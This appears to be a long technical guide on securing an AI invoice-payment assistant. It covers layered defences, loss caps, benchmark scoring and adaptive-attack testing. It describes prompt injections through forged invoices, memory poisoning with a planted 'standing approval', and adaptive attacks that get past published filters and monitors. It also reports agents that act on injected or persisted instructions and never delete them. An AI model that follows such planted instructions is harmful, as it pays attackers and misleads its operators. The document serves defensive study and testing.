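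The register check matters most against the forged invoice. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a run in which a note on an invoice led a banking assistant to choose the wrong payee. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, and the run ended without a payment. Confirmation prevented an immediate loss, but the run doesn't show whether a person would have noticed the wrong name. A register check allows the software to point out the mismatch.

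Calder's messages are harder to recognise as an attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a document that calls re-entering a password on a certain website "standard procedure". The agent saves this as company policy, although the document never tells it to do anything. Verifying the sender doesn't solve the problem. *MemSentry* (2026), a system that screens memories before an agent saves them, gives a verified outside supplier a trust score of 0.5 out of 1. Calder would count as verified because it really is the company it says it is.

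Once a false approval is in memory, the assistant probably won't remove it. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in agents' memories and scheduled tasks, then ran five later sessions. The instructions kept working with no clear decline. When the researchers told three models that they could inspect and edit their saved files, none corrected or deleted an entry in those sessions. Marking the files as untrusted mostly reduced how often agents saved the instructions, and rarely stopped them from acting on those already saved. The memory tests repeated the same follow-up request, which may overstate the risk for a general assistant but is realistic for one that handles the same suppliers every month.

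### Why the protection doesn't simply multiply

If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the share that gets past both is:

m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

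Here φ measures how strongly the two layers' failures are correlated, and is 0 if they are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks, in which φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for every pair that could be measured. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, the two together would miss 3.7% at the lower value and about 7.8% at the higher one. Those values may not apply to invoice fraud, but they are a good reason to choose layers that use different evidence. A cleverly worded email might mislead both a filter and a monitor, but it can't change the account number in the register.

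### The most the company could lose

The daily cap and the time between audits limit the loss from payments that nobody approved:

maximum loss = daily cap × working days until someone stops the payments

The limit is £10,000 × 5 = £50,000 with a weekly audit and £10,000 with a daily one. These figures assume that the team stops payments as soon as the audit finds a problem. If payments continue for one more day while someone investigates, the limits rise to £60,000 and £20,000.

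The audit also has to recognise the bad payments. If it never does, the cap allows losses of up to £200,000 a month. Suppose Calder adds 4% to eight £1,000 orders each month. That costs the company £320 a month, or £3,840 a year, but every invoice stays within the 5% allowance. A daily audit that checks invoices one at a time would pass them all, so it should also keep a running total of each supplier's overcharges.

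The cap must leave room for normal work. If the invoices that need no approval average £450 and about 17 arrive each day, they use roughly £7,600 of the £10,000 cap. If 30 arrive on the last day of the month, they total £13,500, so about eight have to wait until the next day or go to a person. The assistant should never be able to raise its own cap to clear the queue.

### How many approvals people face

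Each month, 24 invoices have a new or changed payee, and 40 others exceed the £1,500 limit. People therefore review 64 invoices, or about three a day, and the payment system handles the other 336 automatically. If each payee check takes 15 minutes because someone has to call the supplier, and each large payment takes three minutes, the reviews take eight hours a month.

Raising the single-payment limit would reduce this work without changing the maximum loss from unapproved payments, which depends on the daily cap. But larger automatic payments would use up the cap sooner, and a single bad payment could cost more.

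The cap doesn't cover payments that a person approves by mistake. In the approval study described earlier, volunteers accepted about a quarter of the bad requests even with the best display. At that rate, an attacker who sent one forged bank change a month would succeed about three times a year. The software should block payments to a changed account until the approver records who confirmed the change and which phone number from the register was used to reach them. Someone other than the approver should update the register.

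### Where the measures conflict

Adding more defences can stop an assistant from doing its job. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 configurations of 13 defences, alone and in combination. Without any defence, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One combination of four defences blocked every attack in the main test, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. With a lighter pair, which marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted the available tools, the agent completed 77.5%, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Attacks tailored to each combination succeeded 8% of the time in both cases, so the four defences gave no better protection than the pair against these attacks.

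Interactions between defences caused 30 of the 38 task failures in the four-defence combination. In a related test, one defence added marker characters to a file's ID, and the agent then couldn't find the file. The same thing could happen to an order number in the invoice assistant. Preserving information about where cleaned text came from raised the combination's task completion from 5% to 35%. The team should therefore run ordinary invoices through the complete system every time it adds a measure.

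**A fixed plan makes exceptions harder to handle.** Some invoices cover two orders, and some deliveries arrive in parts. As in Kaer, the planner should receive only a reason from a short list, such as "order number missing" or "partial delivery", and each reason should have a fixed response. Anything else goes to a person. If 20 invoices a month go to a person this way, approvals rise from 64 to 84. The team should therefore add a fixed response for any exception that keeps recurring.

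**Forgetting makes it harder to learn suppliers' habits.** The assistant saves time if it remembers that Harlow puts the order number in the subject line. A free-text note could combine that useful fact with a false approval, and *memorywire* sends such mixed entries to a person for review. The invoice assistant can avoid this by saving habits only in fixed fields, such as where the order number appears and which day invoices usually arrive. If a supplier plants a false value, the assistant fails to find an order and asks for help. However, it can't learn a habit that has no field.

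Memory defences can also interfere with one another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a first attempt to combine four of them, in which the component that ranks memories lost access to the store and failed on every question. This was fixed before the reported tests because it caused a visible crash, but a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

**More alarms leave less attention for each one.** Reducing the 5% allowance to 1% would catch Calder's overcharges sooner. But if 10% of the 336 automatic invoices have small, honest differences, a person would have to make about 34 more decisions a month, for a total of 98, or nearly five a day. Adding up the differences by supplier gives better evidence of Calder's behaviour and requires one review instead of dozens.

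### Comparison with a six-part architecture

Xiang and colleagues propose a general architecture with six parts: an orchestrator, an approver, a plan, an executor, a policy and an enforcer. It works as a loop:

1. The orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the task into a plan for doing the work and a policy that states what is allowed.
2. The approver, usually another model, checks the plan and policy and can ask a person about them.
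3. The executor proposes an action based on the plan.
4. The enforcer compares the action with the policy and allows or blocks it.
5. The executor receives the result or the refusal and reports back, and the orchestrator may then change the plan or policy.

The invoice assistant has a version of each part. People wrote its main plan and policy in advance, and the payment system acts as the enforcer. The assistant needs an orchestrator only for exceptions. This simpler arrangement is possible because most invoices follow the same steps, whereas Xiang and colleagues designed their architecture for general-purpose agents whose work is harder to predict.

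Their architecture handles Harlow's forged invoice well if the policy includes the register check. But it has no component for long-term memory and treats the user's request as trusted, so notes added to that request could introduce Calder's "standing approval", as they could with CaMeL.

It also doesn't check for drift across tasks. The policy can depend on earlier steps in a run, but nothing compares this month's payments with last year's. The update loop could even help Calder, because each message might justify a small change to the policy and the approver might find each change reasonable.

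An assistant with memory therefore also needs the source labels, master file and drift audit described earlier. The approver should compare every proposed policy change with the master file, and the audit should be able to stop the executor.

### What to add first on a small budget

The cheapest safe start is to let the assistant prepare payments but not make them. *A2AS* (2025) recommends read-only access for an invoice assistant, as well as human confirmation of bank accounts. In this example, people would have to approve all 400 invoices, or 20 a day, which is too many for long. A few weeks would still show which invoices cause problems and what limits would suit normal work. The team can then add the other measures in this order:

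1. **Set hard limits.** Make the register read-only, remove unnecessary tools, and put the account check, order check and caps in the payment system. Keep memory switched off.
2. **Set up approvals.** Require a call to a known number for every changed account, and send disputed charges to the buyer.
3. **Run a daily audit.** A simple script can compare payments with the register and orders, and add up each supplier's overcharges. The assistant can now start making small payments on its own.
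4. **Separate reading from planning.** Use the quarantined model and its fixed form, so that supplier emails never reach the model that handles exceptions.
5. **Add limited memory.** Save only the habits that would prevent frequent delays, in fixed fields with recorded sources.
6. **Add filters and model-based monitors.** Keep them only if they catch attacks that the other measures miss and don't create too many false alarms.

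The team should start with a model that is well trained to resist injection, since this requires no extra building. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts a safety-trained model and filtering of tool results first in its minimal set of defences. For payments, fixed checks should come before filters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a deterministic output filter stopped every leak of secret information in 15,000 attacks. A combination of defences that relied on the model still allowed some leaks, although it made the worst ones much less severe. The tests measured leaks, not payments, but an account check also doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

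The invoice team should give the assistant more freedom in stages and reduce it after a failure, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend. Their guidance describes a procurement agent whose owner gave it broad access and reviewed its permissions only at the start. An attacker later took over a minor tool connected to the agent and used the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The invoice team should therefore review the assistant's permissions whenever it connects a new tool, and restrict the assistant to preparing drafts again if auditors find a payment they can't explain.

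## Testing the design against attackers who adapt

The invoice assistant shouldn't pay anyone on its own until its team has tried to break it. A team that only replays published attacks may get a perfect score for a defence that fails against an attacker who has studied it. The test therefore has to include attackers who adapt to the defence, and also measure how much ordinary work the defence prevents.

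### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many of the success rates in earlier sections come from AgentDojo. To build this benchmark, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, wrote 97 tasks for users and 27 goals for attackers, then paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
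| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. After the run, ordinary code checks the simulated bank's records to see which payments went through. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

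The benchmark produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is met. A low attack success rate means little without the other two scores, because an agent that refuses everything, or is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, scores 0%.

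Many developers have tested their defences only against the ready-made attack texts in AgentDojo, but real attackers can choose their words after the defence is in place. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against such limited testing from the start, since it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. A filter may learn the wording of the published texts, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many newer models have probably trained on them as well.

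### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

*PIPETTE* (2026) points out that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers usually mean an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers mean one who refines an attack by trying it repeatedly. A demanding test includes both.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. For each one, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and gave it ample computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

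| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

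Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. The original SecAlign did somewhat better in earlier tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, where adaptive attacks succeeded 46% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on another.

On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A team that relies only on automated attacks will therefore miss some weaknesses, although the two efforts weren't equal, since hundreds of people try more varied ideas than one program. The rates in the table come from different benchmarks, so they shouldn't be used to rank the defences.

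All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text the attacker wrote. None of them enforces a fixed policy on the agent's actions, so these results don't show whether such a policy would withstand adaptive attacks.

### Whether checks outside the model hold up

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was a hand-written message aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules.

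| Attack success | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the test was mild. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it may simply have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that wording meant to make the message seem acceptable to the rule-updating model also made the agent less likely to act on it. They didn't test the adaptive message on an undefended agent, which would have helped show whether the attack was weak or the defence was strong. The office tasks add no information about Progent, because the small model didn't follow the injections in them even without it. Without those tasks, the three averages are about 39%, 6%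 and 4%.

The study also covers only one model and one attack template. It includes no automated optimisation of attacks and no attacks limited to actions that the rules already allow. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

A stronger test followed the same month. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, attacked ten defences on five models, using a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds and saw only how often each version worked. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

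| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (a plan, with a model that checks departures from it) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Progent did better than the filters. Adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against it, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where each value came from, also resisted these attacks well. DRIFT was more vulnerable because it relies on a model to judge text during the run.

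This is better evidence for checks outside the model, but some of AutoDojo's researchers also designed ROPE. The test was also much easier to withstand than Nasr and colleagues' campaign, because the attacker didn't know which defence it faced and had only six rounds. However, knowing more about a defence doesn't always help an automated attacker. When Ma and colleagues revealed PIGuard's internal scores, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on passing the filter and wrote less effective instructions. A team should therefore run the attack both with and without such knowledge and report the higher success rate.

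A monitor can stop a fooled model from carrying out an attacker's instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models behind a monitor that tied permissions to the user's task, using fixed attacks that did not adapt to the monitor. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

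The policy can still be the weak point. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios when a language model had selected the policy, but in none of the scenarios in the other three settings. This is another reason for a person to write the rules about payments.

### Measuring the lost work

AgentDojo can make a restrictive defence look more practical than it is. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result, so holding the agent to its first plan lowers its score only slightly. Like most benchmarks, AgentDojo also includes few instructions that the agent ought to follow. Xiang and colleagues say that such benchmarks can make defences seem both more useful and more secure than they are.

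Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to fill this gap. It has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. The attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as an advertisement on a web page.

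| Defence, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing any task. Progent's rule-updating model had to choose among many more tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything the agent needed. These figures may understate how well defences that rely on people work, because the researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation.

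Meta SecAlign, which runs on its own model, completed 55.0% of tasks on AgentDyn and let through 9.0% of attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may be the more practical approach. But AgentDyn uses fixed attacks, which it describes as relatively weak against the latest models, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat the same defence 96% of the time. A designer who relied on AgentDyn alone would therefore choose a defence that fails against a determined attacker. Adaptive attack rates alone are not enough either, because a defence that does well on them might stop the agent from completing most of its tasks.

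The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, and 54.2% when the user had let a document determine what to do, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used were of the second kind. A team should test with its own users' requests, including the vague ones.

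### A test that covers both threats

AgentDojo, AgentDyn and AutoDojo all test one task at a time, so a good score on them doesn't show whether an agent can resist an attacker like Calder Tools, which spent weeks manipulating the invoice assistant's memory. A team can test for both single-task and long-running attacks by running the following procedure on a copy of the whole system with simulated payments.

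**1. The test plan should state what the attacker knows and can write.** The team should test at least three attackers: one who knows only what the assistant does, one who has read its design and policy, and one who controls the model completely. To test the last, the team can replace the model with a script that proposes every harmful action it can, and see what the monitor lets through. Aljumaily and colleagues did something similar with 33 harmful variations of tool calls. A list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of them, simple parameter checks 18, stricter checks 6, and task-specific permissions 1. In their simulations, the simple and stricter checks performed equally well until the attacker began varying the parameters.

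The other two attackers need to be tested against the model that the company will use. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections optimised on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, although some attacks developed against GPT-5 succeeded. Testing on a smaller substitute could therefore miss attacks that work on the company's model.

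**2. Tests should vary the number of attempts and the kinds of attack.** The team should report the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as some system cards do. Repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in US government tests, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The team should also list the kinds of attack it tried. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique. The general attacker had not fully exploited that technique.

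**3. To test for goal hijacking, the team could run many sessions with memory on.** Each trial would cover a whole campaign, starting with a clean copy of the assistant and simulating 60 working days of invoices. An attacker playing Calder sends a message each week, sees which invoices the assistant pays, and adjusts the next message, much as AgentLAB's attacker does from turn to turn. The team also runs the same 60 days without an attacker for comparison. At the end, it checks the assistant's notes as well as the payments, since a false rule in the notes may not have caused a bad payment yet.

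**4. The test should include legitimate changes of goal.** Otherwise, a system that can never change its goal would get full marks. In some campaigns, the manager raises the 5% allowance for delivery charges in the master file, while in others a supplier claims that the manager has raised it. The assistant should follow the manager's change and ignore the supplier's claim.

**5. Report the costs and delays with the attack success rate.**

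| Measure | What to count for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Campaigns that led to a bad payment or a false rule in memory |
| Utility | Honest invoices paid correctly, with and without an attack |
| Cost | Model calls, delay and staff time per invoice |
| False alarms | Alarms in runs without an attacker, including after legitimate changes |
| Time to detection | Working days, and money lost, from the first harmful change to the alarm |

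An average detection time can be misleading if it leaves out undetected attacks. Suppose the audit catches six of ten campaigns after an average of 12 days and fails to catch the other four within 60 days. The team should report "six of ten caught within 60 days" and give the 12-day average only alongside that figure.

Finally, the team can repeat the test, switching off one measure at a time. If removing the input filter reduces false alarms and changes nothing else, the assistant works better without it.

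### What a score of zero means

Suppose the team runs 300 trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

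If none of 300 attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 3/300, or 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. That may be too high for an assistant that strangers can email every day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 trials without a successful attack.

The trials must also be independent, and benchmark cases often aren't. AgentDojo's 629 cases share only 27 attacker goals. If no attack succeeds, the limit is about 0.5% when all the cases are independent, but about 11% in the extreme case where cases with the same goal all succeed or fail together, because they then count as only 27 trials. Slow attacks are even harder to rule out. Thirty 60-day campaigns take 1,800 simulated days but count as only 30 trials, so the limit is 10% with no successes. If the team fixes a weakness and reruns the attack that exposed it,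 a pass shows that the fix works on that attack but doesn't add an independent trial.

Above all, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all 389 fixed attacks that Ma and colleagues ran, which by the rule of three suggests a success rate of at most 0.8%. But their adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.
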